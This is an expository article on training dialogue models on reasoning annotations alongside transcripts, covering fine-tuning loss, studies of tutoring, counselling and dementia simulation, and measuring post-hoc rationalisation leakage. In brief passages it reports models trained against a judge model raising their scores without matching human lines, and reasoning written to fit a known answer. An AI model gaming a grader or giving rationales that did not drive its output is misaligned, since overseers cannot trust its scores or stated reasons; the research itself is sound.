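# Training dialogue models on annotated reasoning as well as on what people said

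## What a dialogue model learns from transcripts alone

A dialogue model is a language model that produces the next turn in a conversation from what the two speakers have said so far. Developers usually build one in two stages. In pretraining, they train a neural network to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. In fine-tuning, they train the same network further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as transcripts of good tutors, counsellors or negotiators at work.

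Transcripts record what people said but seldom why. *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts* (2025) treats human writing as a compressed record of the thinking behind it. Conversation is an extreme case, since a counsellor may form a judgement about a client but say only "How long has this been going on?" Some researchers therefore add a reasoning annotation to each turn, stating the thoughts, plan or reasons behind it, and train models on both. How much the annotations can add depends on what a model already learns from plain fine-tuning, which uses the conversations alone.

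### The loss and what it rewards

Call the conversation so far the context, x, and the next turn the reply, y. A transcript of n turns yields n − 1 such pairs. Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026), in *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, cut 11,118 everyday dialogues into 76,052 training pairs this way. Training then adjusts the network to make this quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

L = − Σ log p(y | x)

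The sum runs over all the pairs, and p(y | x) is the probability the model gives to the human's exact reply, calculated by multiplying the probabilities of its successive tokens. A token given probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one given 0.01 adds 4.6. Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues (2026) use the same loss for pupils' turns in online maths tutoring in *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*. In the experiment by Gandhi and colleagues, training with this loss raised the mean log-probability of real human replies from −3.56 to −1.72, a roughly sixfold gain in probability if the logarithms are natural.

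The training target is a string of words, so the model gets full credit for producing those words, even for a different reason, and no direct credit for a paraphrase that makes the same move in the conversation. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to training models, describes how the resulting model picks up the format, phrasing and shape of a good answer, and copies the expert's path without learning why it was good.

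### One reply, four reasons

A tutor asks a primary-school pupil for the value of 6 times 9 + 2. The pupil answers 99. The tutor suggests looking at it together and asks for 6 times 9 first. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, print this exchange with several such replies. The question comes from a set of 700 real tutoring conversations that Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Novice-Expert Gap via Models of Decision-Making*, collected. Any of these thoughts could lie behind the tutor's reply:

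- The tutor cannot see where 99 came from, and wants to find out whether the multiplication or the addition went wrong.
- The tutor takes 99 for a guess, and wants to give a lost pupil a smaller question that the pupil can get right.
- The tutor believes that the pupil added before multiplying, and means the word "first" as a hint about the order.
- The tutor has no view of this pupil at all, and answers every mistake by turning the opening step of the problem back into a question.

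The tutor with the third thought is probably wrong about the pupil, since adding first gives 6 times 11, or 66, which isn't what the pupil wrote, but that tutor still gives the same reply as the others. The four tutors would reply differently only if the situation changed. If the pupil had written 66, the tutor looking for the mistake would already have found it and could go straight to the order of operations, while the tutor with the fixed habit would still ask for 6 times 9. If the pupil had written 57, one more than the right answer, the hint about order would make no sense. The transcript contains only one wrong answer and one question, so it doesn't record any of these differences.

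In symbols, write z for the thought behind a turn. The probability of a reply is then a sum over all the thoughts that might have led to it:

p(y | x) = Σ p(y | x, z) · p(z | x)

Here p(z | x) is the chance that a speaker in this situation has thought z, and p(y | x, z) is the chance that someone with that thought says y. Suppose that 60% of tutors would be trying to find the slip, that half of those would use exactly these words, and that no other thought leads to them. The total probability is 0.30. Suppose instead that 50% would be hinting at the order of operations and that 60% of those would use these words, again only with that thought. The total is still 0.30, and the loss is 1.20 in both cases. Plain fine-tuning fits the total and has no term for the probabilities that make it up. The total it fits is also not quite the sum above, because, as *Variational Reasoning for Language Models*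 (2025) points out, the probability a model gives to an answer when it skips the thinking differs from the probability summed over its possible thoughts. Methods that train on thoughts include z in the objective.

Conversely, one strategy can produce many transcripts. *Grounded in Reality* (2025) gives the example of two doctors who cover the same critical points about a patient in different orders, and argues that fine-tuning learns a single path. That claim is a little too strong, because with both doctors in the data, the loss spreads probability over both orders, though nothing in the loss marks them as the same plan.

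A large corpus narrows down which strategies could explain a tutor's replies, since tutors with different strategies will eventually meet a pupil to whom they would reply differently. Cho and colleagues offer evidence that transcripts contain this information. They gave 320 of the tutoring conversations to the language model GPT-4o, asked it to write out the expert teachers' thinking as decision steps, and had it follow those steps with new pupils. The quality of its replies was unstable when the steps were drawn from one to three conversations, but with more conversations the replies consistently scored above the experts' own. Cho and colleagues interpret this improvement as a sign that the model had extracted decision patterns and had not merely copied the teachers' manner.

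Their own breakdown of the results weakens that reading somewhat. The extracted steps' largest gain over steps that expert teachers had worked out in interviews was in how caring the replies sounded. The gain in usefulness was small and not statistically significant. The experiment also used a strong model that was explicitly told to look for the thinking. Fine-tuning gives no such instruction, and most of the tokens the model must predict concern wording.

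### Tests that separate strategy from surface

A strategy is the rule by which a speaker chooses what kind of thing to say in a given situation, as distinct from the wording. Surface imitation reproduces the wording, tone and format of human turns without the choices that produced them. A single good reply is compatible with either, so telling them apart takes tests of behaviour:

- Give the model contexts that it has not seen, and check whether it makes the right kind of move (asks, hints, concedes), whatever words it uses.
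- Keep the last message fixed and change the situation around it. A pupil who writes 99 just after correctly giving 54 for the product needs a question about the addition. A model that responds to the wording of the last message will ask both pupils the same thing.
- Look for transfer, meaning trained behaviour that appears in situations unlike those in the training data.
- If the model writes out a thought before its reply, swap in a different thought and see whether the reply changes with it.

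The swap is possible only with models that state their thoughts. A reply that follows the new thought shows that the thought influenced it, but doesn't show that the model has good judgement. The other tests apply to any dialogue model, including one trained only on transcripts.

### What fine-tuned models pick up

Dialogue models readily learn style from transcripts. For *REALTALK*, Lee, Maharana and colleagues (2025) recruited ten young Americans who each exchanged messages with two partners over three weeks. For each person, they fine-tuned a model on one conversation, had it continue the other as that person, and compared each generated message with the real one.

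| Comparison with the real message | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on whether the speaker reflects on their own feelings or thoughts | 62% | 77% |
| Agreement on whether the speaker asks a clarifying or follow-up question, or does similar work to keep a shared understanding | 40% | 62% |
| Error in empathy score (0 to 6 scale) | 1.80 | 1.24 |
| Overlap in wording (0 to 1) | 0.14 | 0.14 |
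| Similarity of meaning (0 to 1) | 0.76 | 0.78 |

The changes in the first three rows are statistically significant and those in the last two are not. Lee and colleagues conclude that the models learned how each person talks but got hardly any closer to what the person says. Some of that gap is due to the nature of small talk, since a model can't learn from chat logs what somebody did last night. The second row is also hard to classify as style, because asking a follow-up question is a choice about what to do in the conversation. The change in that row may reflect a little strategy, but it may equally reflect the model learning how often this person asks such questions, which would raise the agreement even if the model had not learned when to ask them.

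*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023), the best-known warning about surface imitation, reports on open models fine-tuned on ChatGPT's answers. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the imitators' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the most heavily trained imitator also did so 81% of the time, compared with 13% for the model before imitation training and 83% for a second answer from ChatGPT. But on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, training on ChatGPT's answers to a broad range of questions lowered a 13-billion-parameter model's score from 20 to 15, while ChatGPT scored 31.

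The models Gudibande and colleagues studied are long out of date, and they mostly lacked knowledge. When the researchers trained on ChatGPT's answers to questions of the same type as the test, the score rose to 27. The study's lasting lesson for evaluation is that people without expertise or time took a confident, well-organised answer for a correct one. It provides less evidence on whether a model learns choices.

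Later experiments address that question more directly, but their results conflict. In *HumanLM*, Wu, Choi and colleagues (2026) trained models to write as particular people would in settings such as news comments, book reviews and emails. Another language model scored how closely each generated response matched the real one on key points such as stance and emotion. Plain fine-tuning lowered the average score of an 8-billion-parameter model from 9.5 to 6.5 out of 100. The fine-tuned responses matched the users' tone, including their emojis, but ran too long and often took the opposite side of the question. The model therefore clearly failed the test of making the right move in an unseen context.

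Scarlatos and colleagues found a milder result with simulated pupils. Their fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model made the same type of move as the real pupil (offering an answer, for example) in 67% of turns. GPT-4.1, a much stronger model given a simple instruction to act like a student, matched the pupil's move in 50%. So the transcripts did teach the model something about choosing a move, but only at a coarse level. When the real pupil made a mistake, the fine-tuned model made the same mistake only about 7% of the time, and it was slightly worse than GPT-4.1 at matching whether the pupil got the answer right.

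Gandhi and colleagues, working with short everyday dialogues, had two people choose between a model's line and the real next line without knowing which was which. The model won 37% of these comparisons before training and 47% after fine-tuning on the dialogues alone, where 50% would mean parity with the human. When it failed, it had not registered the situation. When one speaker says that their cat ran away and that they still hope she will return, the model asks whether they know where she went. Playing a mother, it tells her sick child, "Maybe you should go to the doctor". Both lines are fluent, and a reader who saw only the last message might accept them.

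Part of the disagreement comes from who does the scoring. Gandhi and colleagues also trained models to score well with a judge model. Those models' scores rose, but they never won a comparison against human lines. This is a reason to treat the scores in *HumanLM* with caution, although its plainly fine-tuned model was never trained against a judge and so had no chance to learn to exploit one. Wu and colleagues ran a study with 111 people but did not include plain fine-tuning in it. On present evidence, plain fine-tuning reliably teaches tone and sometimes teaches the broad type of move, but it mostly fails to teach finer choices, such as which side to take or which misconception to act out.

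A dialogue model trained only on transcripts can learn common phrases without learning when to use them. *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2018) describes a bot trained on the words of people haggling over second-hand goods. Because phrases such as "deal" and "I can do that" are frequent in negotiations, the bot produced them early and accepted poor prices.

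He and colleagues tried to solve this by labelling the move. They reduced each turn to a negotiation act such as propose(price=150), drawn from fewer than ten types, and trained one component to choose the next act and another to word it. The resulting bot negotiated better deals after learning from the same human dialogues. In *Towards Emotional Support Dialog Systems*, Liu and colleagues (2021) applied the idea to counselling with ESConv, a collection of 1,300 conversations in which crowd workers with some training support a person in distress. Each supporter's turn carries one of eight labels, which *Right Destination, Wrong Journey* (2026) lists as question, affirmation and reassurance, reflection of feelings, restatement, providing suggestions, information, self-disclosure, and others. One label per turn is often too few, since *Modeling Multiple Support Strategies within a Single Turn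 for Emotional Support Conversations* (2026) reports two or more strategies in 17.7% of the supporters' turns. A coarse label also doesn't solve the puzzle of the maths tutor, because "question" correctly describes the reply under all four thoughts. Wang and colleagues had teachers mark the pupil's error, the strategy and the intention behind it, which distinguishes most of the four. Free text can distinguish them all, and in 2021 the Visible Thoughts Project set out to collect such thoughts from writers. More recently, *METRO* (2026) used language models to extract both the moves and the planning behind them from expert transcripts.

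A model trained on strategies written as free text can learn their form without their substance. In *StrategyBench* (2026), fine-tuning made the strategies that a model wrote for solving problems more concise, better formatted and more consistent between attempts, but the answers reached with them were correct slightly less often.

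## Thoughts written by speakers and experts

Researchers can ask people why they say what they say, but when they ask matters. A speaker who already knows the reply may give an after-the-fact rationale, a thought that explains the reply but did not lead to it.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, began paying fiction writers in 2021 for thoughts they wrote down while composing. Wang and colleagues had teachers record their decisions before replying to a pupil. In *ThoughtTrace*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) collected private notes from people while they were chatting with AI assistants. In *Proactive Conversational Agents with Inner Thoughts*, Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025) asked members of group chats to review each conversation after it ended.

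| Collection | A typical record | Payment | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | About 250 words of free text per step | $20 a step, later $10 | Intended for fine-tuning |
| Wang and colleagues | An error, a strategy and an intention, each from a list | $40 an hour | Added to a model's prompt |
| Jin and colleagues | A phrase or short sentence | An hourly rate above the minimum wage | Predicting users' messages, and training an assistant |
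| Liu and colleagues | Spoken recollections | $14 a person | Criteria in a model's prompt |

### Writing the thoughts first

In *Visible Thoughts Project and Bounty Announcement*, Nate Soares of MIRI, writing as So8res (2021), proposed that training language models to produce visible thoughts would make them easier to understand. It might also make them more capable, though that wasn't the goal. The data would come from text adventures, in which a player types an action and a game master describes what happens next. Language models could already run such games with modest success, and an introspective author could plausibly write down how and why they would compose the next passage.

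The author writes the game master's thoughts before each passage, and the player never sees them. The notation separates several kinds:

- Plain text holds reasoning inside the fictional world, such as what a character knows.
- Round brackets hold reasoning about the story as a story, such as what the player is probably wondering.
- Square brackets hold facts to remember, such as a character's name.
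- Curly braces, which are optional, hold moments when the game master notices that the plot has stalled and needs rethinking.

In So8res's example, the player's character hears a shout at a magical academy and asks a roommate, Lior, what it was. The author first notes that the shout came from Morven, a fire mage about to attack a zombie, and that Lior recognises the voice but doesn't know about the zombie, so he will worry about a fire. Lior then says he hopes Morven isn't about to burn the academy down. A model trained only on the finished story would see a joke about a hot-headed student, while the thoughts also include the zombie and the reason Lior doesn't mention it.

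Thoughts of this kind can leave some details open. In MIRI's guide for its authors, the game master decides in advance only that a magical creature will appear, and it becomes a centaur only in the passage. In the earlier notation, z narrows the choice of y without fixing it. The two writers of one sample run took turns, so neither wrote both a thought and the passage that followed it. Whenever a thought left out something the passage needed, the writer of the passage noticed immediately. One contributor tried adding thoughts to finished passages and found this much harder than thinking first and writing afterwards.

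So8res estimated that a skilled author would need two months to write a run of 1,000 steps, which would come to 300,000 words, mostly thoughts. A useful data set might need 100 runs, or about 20 years of one author's work. MIRI offered $20,000 for each of the first ten runs and a further $1 million for a batch of 100. That is about 7 cents a word for the early runs and 3 cents for the large batch. MIRI also intended the money to attract a manager who could organise a pool of writers, because it had tried to run the project privately in mid-2021 and found progress too slow.

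The first submission to meet the standard, a partial run of 266 steps, arrived in January 2022 and earned its team $5,320. MIRI (2021) noted on its own copy of the announcement that by March 2023 the $20,000 prizes had ended, some approved runs were still in production, and new runs would earn $10 a step. MIRI stopped recruiting writers in October 2023. MIRI's *May 2024 Newsletter* (2024) announced the end of the project and recalled the hope of creating a new type of data set for training models to show more of their inner workings.

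Three years after the announcement, a commenter on it pointed to models with visible reasoning, including DeepSeek, QwQ and OpenAI's o1-preview (which partly hides its reasoning from users), but doubted that thought-annotated texts had produced them. So a model can learn to write thoughts without data like MIRI's. Whether a game master's own reasons would teach a model to run a better or more predictable game is a separate question.

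### Teachers' decisions

Wang and colleagues wanted shorter records from experts. They used cognitive task analysis, which identifies the decisions behind skilled work through observation and interviews. Two experienced maths teachers rewrote real tutors' replies to pupils' mistakes, then met the researchers weekly to discuss what they had noticed, how they wanted to react, and why. Two more teachers checked that the resulting scheme matched how they worked.

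Under this scheme, called Bridge, the teacher picks one of seven descriptions of the error, such as a guess or a careless slip. The teacher then picks one of eleven strategies and one of eleven intentions before writing a reply. For instance, the teacher can use the strategy of asking a question with the intention of either diagnosing the mistake or hinting at it.

The lists leave out the mathematics so that tutors who don't know a topic well can still use them. This loses some detail. For the pupil who answered 99 to 6 times 9 + 2, a teacher can record a careless slip, but not whether the multiplication or the addition went wrong. The lists also make the records cheap to produce. Each item took a teacher 2 to 10 minutes, or $1.30 to $6.70, including the reply.

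To test how useful the decisions were, Wang and colleagues included them in the prompt for each reply by three language models. Other teachers compared each model's reply with the original tutor's, without knowing who had written which, and rated which they would rather use on a scale from −2 (strongly prefer the tutor's) to 2 (strongly prefer the model's).

| Decisions in the prompt | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Llama-2 |
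|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| The expert teacher's | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| The model's own | 1.02 | 0.36 | 0.91 |
| Random | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.35 |

Replies written by the expert teachers scored 1.26. Their decisions raised GPT-4's score by 76%. With random decisions, its score was about two thirds lower than with expert ones. The paper's abstract gives this drop as 97%, which doesn't match its results. Even a random error label usually implies that the pupil made a mistake, so the gap between random and expert decisions probably reflects how well the decisions fit the pupil. In one exchange, a pupil says that 15 − 6 is 11. GPT-4 congratulated the pupil when it was given no decisions, only gave the right answer when it was given random ones, and split 15 into 10 and 5 to work through the subtraction when it was given the teacher's.

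The case for paying teachers depends on the model. GPT-4 did as well with its own decisions as with the teachers', and Llama-2 did better with its own. GPT-3.5 usually chose to correct the mistake directly, and its replies scored lower than when it made no explicit decision. The teachers' judgement was therefore most useful to GPT-3.5. These comparisons are fairly small, with 40 pairs of replies for each model and condition and three raters for each pair.

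None of the three models had been trained on the decisions. Wang and colleagues did fine-tune two older models, Flan-T5 and GODEL, but left out the results because the replies were so poor. Bridge therefore gives good evidence that giving a model a suitable decision improves its reply, but it doesn't show that a model would learn to make such decisions from 700 annotated conversations.

### What users think of the assistant

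Jin and colleagues collected thoughts from people who were using an assistant. They recruited 1,058 people through Prolific, a website for paid study participants. Each person spent up to ten minutes on each of two everyday tasks of their own choosing, with help from one of 20 language models. Participants could click a button under each of their messages to note why they sent it, and one under each of the assistant's replies to note their reaction. The assistant never saw these notes.

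The study produced 10,174 thoughts across 2,155 conversations. Most are 4 to 20 tokens long, a small fraction of the length MIRI asked for, but they can still reveal a lot that the messages leave out. One user asked for help preparing for a trip. Their notes show an anxious, inexperienced traveller who found the assistant's checklist generic and noticed that it ignored the conference they were going to. Their next message asked only for a more structured breakdown.

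Jin and colleagues asked GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, then frontier models, to infer the thoughts from the conversation. A judge model scored each guess against the real note from 1 to 5, where 2 meant minimal overlap and 3 partial overlap. The average was 2.93 for reasons and 2.54 for reactions, although the models could usually see the user's next message when they guessed a reaction.

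These scores look worse than GPT-4's success in choosing its own teaching decisions, but GPT-4 only had to find a decision that led to a good reply, and several might have done so. The models in *ThoughtTrace* had to find the thought that a particular person reported, which often depended on something outside the conversation, such as a deadline or a worry. Notes from people are hardest to replace when they contain this kind of information.

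Reactions seem to add more information than reasons do, because many of the reasons partly restate the user's request. A judge model scored how much of each thought the user's message already conveyed, and reasons averaged 3.22 out of 5 while reactions averaged 2.00.

Jin and colleagues then tested whether the notes help a model predict a user's next message. With the conversation alone, the three models' predictions scored an average of 21.6 out of 100 for similarity to the real message. Adding the notes on earlier turns raised the average to 30.6, a relative gain of 41.7% but still a low score. Participants could add notes at any time, even after the chat had ended, so some may have been written after the message they helped predict.

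Even an accurate thought can mislead a model. One beginner wanted to play classical music and jazz on the piano within a month. The notes show that this user liked the assistant's realism and disliked its bullet points. Given these notes, all three models predicted that the user would ask for easier songs, and Gemini also predicted a request for ordinary paragraphs. The user asked for neither and told the assistant to stay with jazz and classical music. Without the notes, the models had correctly predicted that the user would stick to those genres. People think many things they don't act on, so a model that learns from their thoughts also has to learn which ones will affect the next message.

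Jin and colleagues also used the notes to create training data. Wherever a user's reaction showed dissatisfaction, a model rewrote the assistant's reply to address the complaint. They then trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, to prefer the rewrites to the originals, rather than to imitate the notes. Its win rate on Arena-Hard, a test of how well models follow instructions, rose from 22.5% to 48.1%, corrected for style.

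The paper's summary reports this gain of 25.6 points, but most of it doesn't depend on private thoughts. Rewrites based only on what users said in their next messages brought the same model to 43.6%, so the thoughts added 4.5 points. Some of that may come from having more examples, because the private notes revealed 1,000 cases of dissatisfaction and the messages only 450.

A user's notes on their reactions to an assistant's replies are reasoning annotations for a model that plays the user, since they record the thinking behind that person's turns. They are only feedback for a model that plays the assistant, because they show where a reply went wrong but not why a good assistant would have said something else. Jin and colleagues suggest using the notes to train models that play the user, and point out that *HumanLM*, which trained models to write as particular people, had to rely on synthetic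 thoughts.

They also describe the notes as reported thoughts, which may differ from what people actually thought at the time. Someone who expects to explain a preference may settle on a clearer or more extreme one because it is easier to put into words. People also can't write down judgements they aren't aware of making.

### Recollections, and thoughts that nobody voiced

The records described so far all accompany turns that somebody wrote. Liu and colleagues wanted to know why people in a group chat speak up or stay silent, but a transcript doesn't show when someone decided to say nothing.

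They first showed that the transcript gives little help in predicting who will speak next. When the last message in a group chat addressed someone by name, GPT-4o picked the next speaker correctly 70% of the time. When anyone was free to speak, it was right only 12% of the time, about the same as guessing. GPT-3.5, a weaker model, reached only 16% on these open turns after fine-tuning on chat logs.

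They then recruited 24 people in groups of three. Each group held four ten-minute text conversations, which included planning a trip and a friendly debate. After each one, the participants went through it message by message and told the researchers what they had been thinking, whether they had wanted to say it, and why they had spoken or held back. Two researchers sorted 394 quotations from these sessions into themes, and identified eight motives:

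- relevance to the person's own knowledge or interests (77 mentions)
- a gap in the information (33)
- a fair balance between speakers (33)
- coherence with the last message (30)
- the pace of the chat, including pauses (30)
- the likely effect of the remark (23)
- originality (16)
- urgency (14)

Liu and colleagues put the motives in a prompt instead of training a model on them. Their chatbot generates several possible thoughts during a conversation, rates the strength of the motive for voicing each one from 1 to 5, and speaks when a rating passes a threshold. More than 82% of the time, people preferred it to a system that predicted the next speaker and then wrote a line for that speaker.

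One weakness of recollection is that the participants had the finished conversation in front of them, so the reasons they gave for their remarks are after-the-fact rationales, even if only minutes old. "It was relevant" is also an easy reason to give for almost any remark. Their accounts of what they left unsaid are harder to get another way, since no later reader could find those thoughts in the chat.

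### Can experts say what they do?

Asking people for their thoughts assumes that they can state them. The philosopher Michael Polanyi doubted this in 1966, when he wrote that we know more than we can tell. Cho and colleagues tested Polanyi's idea by comparing the teachers' Bridge scheme with the decision steps that GPT-4o had inferred from the tutoring conversations.

In the first experiment, GPT-4o responded to pupils' mistakes in 122 new conversations, using one or the other as guidance. It also scored the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness, care and how human they sounded. Replies guided by the inferred steps scored an average of 0.25 points higher, a small but statistically significant difference.

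In the second experiment, Cho and colleagues recruited people who had never tutored maths, gave each group different guidance, and had each person reply to five pupils. The table shows how much higher an expert teacher's replies to the same mistakes scored than the novices' replies, averaged over usefulness and care. A negative number means the novices scored higher.

| Guidance | Novices | Points behind the expert |
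|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 0.84 |
| The experts' three steps | 87 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o's steps, written without seeing conversations | 85 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o's steps from conversations, limited to three | 94 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o's steps from conversations, no limit | 91 | −0.09 |

The unrestricted steps beat the experts' scheme by 0.52 points. Cho and colleagues read this as support for Polanyi, but much of the difference may come from the form of the guidance. When GPT-4o saw the same conversations but had to fit its advice into three steps, as the experts had, its advantage disappeared (fourth row). The experts' scheme is a set of menus, with "encourage the student" as one strategy among eleven. GPT-4o's unrestricted version is a list of eight instructions, the second of which is to begin by acknowledging the pupil's effort. A novice can follow that immediately, and about 60% of the replies from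 this group opened with something like "Good try", compared with about 40% in the group whose guidance GPT-4o wrote without seeing any conversations. As with GPT-4o's own replies, the clear advantage over the experts' scheme was in care, here 0.82 points.

The scoring is also open to doubt. In the first experiment, GPT-4o rated the expert teachers' replies only about 0.04 points above those it had written without guidance. The teachers who judged replies for Wang and colleagues saw a much larger gap, giving the experts an overall score of 1.02, compared with 0.51 for unguided GPT-4. The two studies used different scales, models and sets of conversations, but GPT-4o's ratings barely distinguished experts from an unguided model, so they are a weak measure of what experts know.

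Cho and colleagues checked GPT-4o's scores against those of eight experienced tutors. The two sets of scores ranked replies similarly for care (a correlation of 0.79), but less so for usefulness (0.54). General tips from a college's web page for tutors did as well overall as the inferred steps, which scored 0.40 points higher on usefulness. That difference is better evidence that GPT-4o had picked up something specific to teaching maths.

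The result also depends on which model does the inferring. It held when Cho and colleagues repeated the first experiment with Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, but with the older and weaker Claude 3 Haiku, the experts' scheme did better than anything the model inferred.

Both experiments test guidance that a model or a person reads before replying, and neither involves fine-tuning. The guidance is also the same for every pupil, whereas a reasoning annotation concerns a single turn. A teacher who writes poor general rules for handling mistakes may still be able to say that a particular pupil was guessing. Cho and colleagues did not use the teachers' decisions about individual pupils, so their results do not show how accurately teachers can report the reason for a particular reply.

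## Reasoning written afterwards by a language model

Thoughts from people are slow and expensive to collect, and for most existing transcripts nobody can ask the speakers what they were thinking. Most reasoning annotations today therefore come from a language model. A developer shows the model a context and the reply, and asks it to write the thought that led from one to the other. The resulting rationale is written after the fact, and not by the speaker who had the thought.

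### How DemMA's makers annotated each turn

Song, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DemMA*, used this method to build a model that plays people with dementia, so that carers and medical students can practise talking to them. Privacy rules make real conversations hard to obtain, so the researchers generated the conversations as well. They wrote personas covering nine subtypes of dementia, each with a background, a personality and a set of memories. Five language-model agents then worked on the conversations:

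1. One worked out which memories the patient could still reach.
2. One planned the content and the emotional course of the conversation.
3. One wrote the patient's words.
4. One added actions, such as lowering the head or sighing.
5. One scored the turn and sent it back if the score was too low.

This produced 2,709 conversations, with an average of about six turns. A further step wrote the reasoning for each turn t:

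E_t = Reason(P, M̂, C_t; U_t, A_t)

Here P is the persona, M̂ the accessible memories, C_t the conversation so far, U_t the patient's words and A_t the actions. The first three are the context and the last two are the reply. The inputs don't include the plan that an agent wrote before the patient's words were produced.

Each DemMA annotation has five fields. In an invented scene, a carer asks a woman with early Alzheimer's disease whether her daughter came this morning. The woman looks around the room and says, "She, um, she comes on Sundays. Is it Sunday?" The annotation below is also invented, but it uses DemMA's fields.

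| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| State of the dialogue | The carer has moved on from breakfast to family visits. |
| Carer's intent | To find out whether she remembers this morning, and to start a pleasant subject. |
| Memory | She can't reach this morning's visit, but she still has the old habit of Sunday visits. |
| Emotion, with a justification from her personality | Uneasy, because she lacks confidence and senses that she ought to know. |
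| Action, with a clinical reason | She looks around for something that will tell her what day it is. |

The justification in the fourth field has to use a category from the World Health Organization's classification of functioning that covers temperament and personality.

Song and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to reason, speak and act in a single pass. Its loss has three parts:

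L = w_p · L_planner + w_u · L_utterance + w_a · L_action

The planner term is the usual next-token loss on the reasoning, and the utterance term is the same loss on the patient's words. The action term scores a yes-or-no prediction for each possible action and counts uncertain predictions more heavily. The three weights w set how much each term contributes to the total loss.

Dementia experts gave DemMA an average of 3.70 out of 5 for realism as a patient, and gave 3.10 to a version trained only on the patients' words. For the quality of longer conversations, the scores were 3.75 and 2.75. The gap in realism was wider when language models were the judges, with scores of 4.29 and 2.99 from GPT-5.2-pro. These results don't isolate the effect of the reasoning, because DemMA also trained on action labels and the comparison model trained on neither. Experts rated DemMA's actions lower than the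 comparison model's for how well they fitted the words and the illness, at 3.50 against 4.00, even though the comparison model had never trained on action labels.

### Reasons that fit too well

An annotator that knows the reply can write a reason that fits the reply but doesn't follow from the context. Take the pupil who answered 99 to 6 times 9 + 2, and the tutor who asked for 6 times 9 first. An annotating model might write this (both thoughts here are invented):

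"The pupil got the multiplication wrong, so I'll go back to 6 times 9."

Nothing the pupil wrote shows that the multiplication went wrong. The annotator got that idea from the tutor's question. The tutor could have had the next thought before choosing any words:

"The answer should be 56, and adding first would give 66, so I can't see where 99 came from. I'll have the pupil take one step at a time."

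That thought leads naturally to the tutor's question, but also to other replies, such as asking the pupil to explain the working. A thought leaks the reply when it contains something the writer could only have learned from the reply. Copied wording is the easiest leak to spot. The thought about multiplication is harder to catch because it reads like a diagnosis.

A model trained on many such thoughts learns to diagnose confidently without evidence. When it later talks to a pupil, it has no reply to consult, so it has to guess. It then decides what to say while writing the thought rather than the reply, but it has no more information at that point.

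Looking at the reply isn't wrong in itself, since a tutor's question is real evidence of what the tutor was thinking. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a thought z lay behind a reply:

p(z | x, y) = p(z | x) · p(y | x, z) / p(y | x)

Here p(z | x) measures how likely the thought was before the reply, and p(y | x, z) measures how well the thought fits the reply. If an annotator weighed both correctly, each thought would appear in its annotations as often as speakers have it, averaged over all the replies they give in that context, and a model could safely learn from those annotations. The problem arises when an annotator looks for the best justification, because it then considers only the fit.

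One way to avoid this is to have the model write the thought without seeing the reply. Gandhi and colleagues had their model write each thought from the context alone, then trained it according to how probable the thought made the real human reply.

*Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes deliberately training a model to produce after-the-fact reasoning, by adding the correct answer to each training question and asking for plausible reasoning to go with it. The method is close to ordinary annotation, except that a dialogue model must later reason without the answer.

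### Measuring leakage, and trying to hide the answer

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, measured how much reasoning depends on an answer that its writer can see. They used questions that people had put to general assistants, with answers from a strong model, and took three measurements:

- Wording is the share of the answer's content words that appear in the reasoning. It leaves out words already in the question and counts rare words more heavily.
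- Steering is how much more certain a model becomes about each next token of the reasoning when it can see the answer.
- Recoverability is how much easier the answer is to predict for a model that has read the reasoning.

Peng and colleagues tried three remedies. The first was to tell the annotator not to reveal the answer until the end, and the second was a more threatening version of that instruction. In the third, a method of their own, the annotator first writes a skeleton of 6 to 12 steps. Each step has one of eight tags, such as planning, inference or backtracking, and a short description of what to do that leaves out the result ("calculate the ratio" rather than "calculate 0.5"). The annotator then writes the full reasoning by following the skeleton, with the answer still in view.

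The table gives the three measurements for reasoning written by a 4-billion-parameter model, scaled so that higher numbers mean more dependence on the answer. The last two columns show Qwen3-8B's scores after fine-tuning on reasoning that a much larger model wrote under the same instructions. ArenaHard tests answers to difficult requests, and MultiChallenge tests whether a model keeps to instructions and facts over a long conversation.

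| Instruction to the annotator | Wording | Steering | Recoverability | ArenaHard | MultiChallenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect question and answer | 41.9 | 47.5 | 52.3 | 50.8 | 38.2 |
| Don't reveal the answer | 40.2 | 52.5 | 50.6 | 51.5 | 35.5 |
| The same, with threats | 40.5 | 52.7 | 49.4 | 52.8 | 33.0 |
| Write a skeleton first | 30.3 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 56.3 | 39.4 |

Telling the annotator to hide the answer removed a few of the answer's words but increased the answer's influence on the writing. It also made the trained model worse at long conversations, which is the result that matters most for dialogue. Peng and colleagues compare this to the psychologist Daniel Wegner's work on people who think of a white bear more because they try not to. Their hypothesis is that a model has to keep track of an answer to avoid it. They leave testing this, which would require looking inside the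 model, to later work.

The skeleton reduced all three kinds of dependence, but far from completely. When the researchers kept a question but changed the answer, the wording of the new reasoning changed almost as much with the skeleton (0.80) as without it (0.81). Some of that change would happen whenever a model rewrites a text, so the comparison can't show how much dependence remains.

Training on leaky reasoning may also harm performance on other tasks. Qwen3-8B scored 70% on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, before any of this training. It scored 33% after training on ordinary after-the-fact reasoning and 40% after training on the skeleton kind. Leakage probably doesn't explain the whole drop, since the training questions contained little hard mathematics and training on text written by another model can also harm performance.

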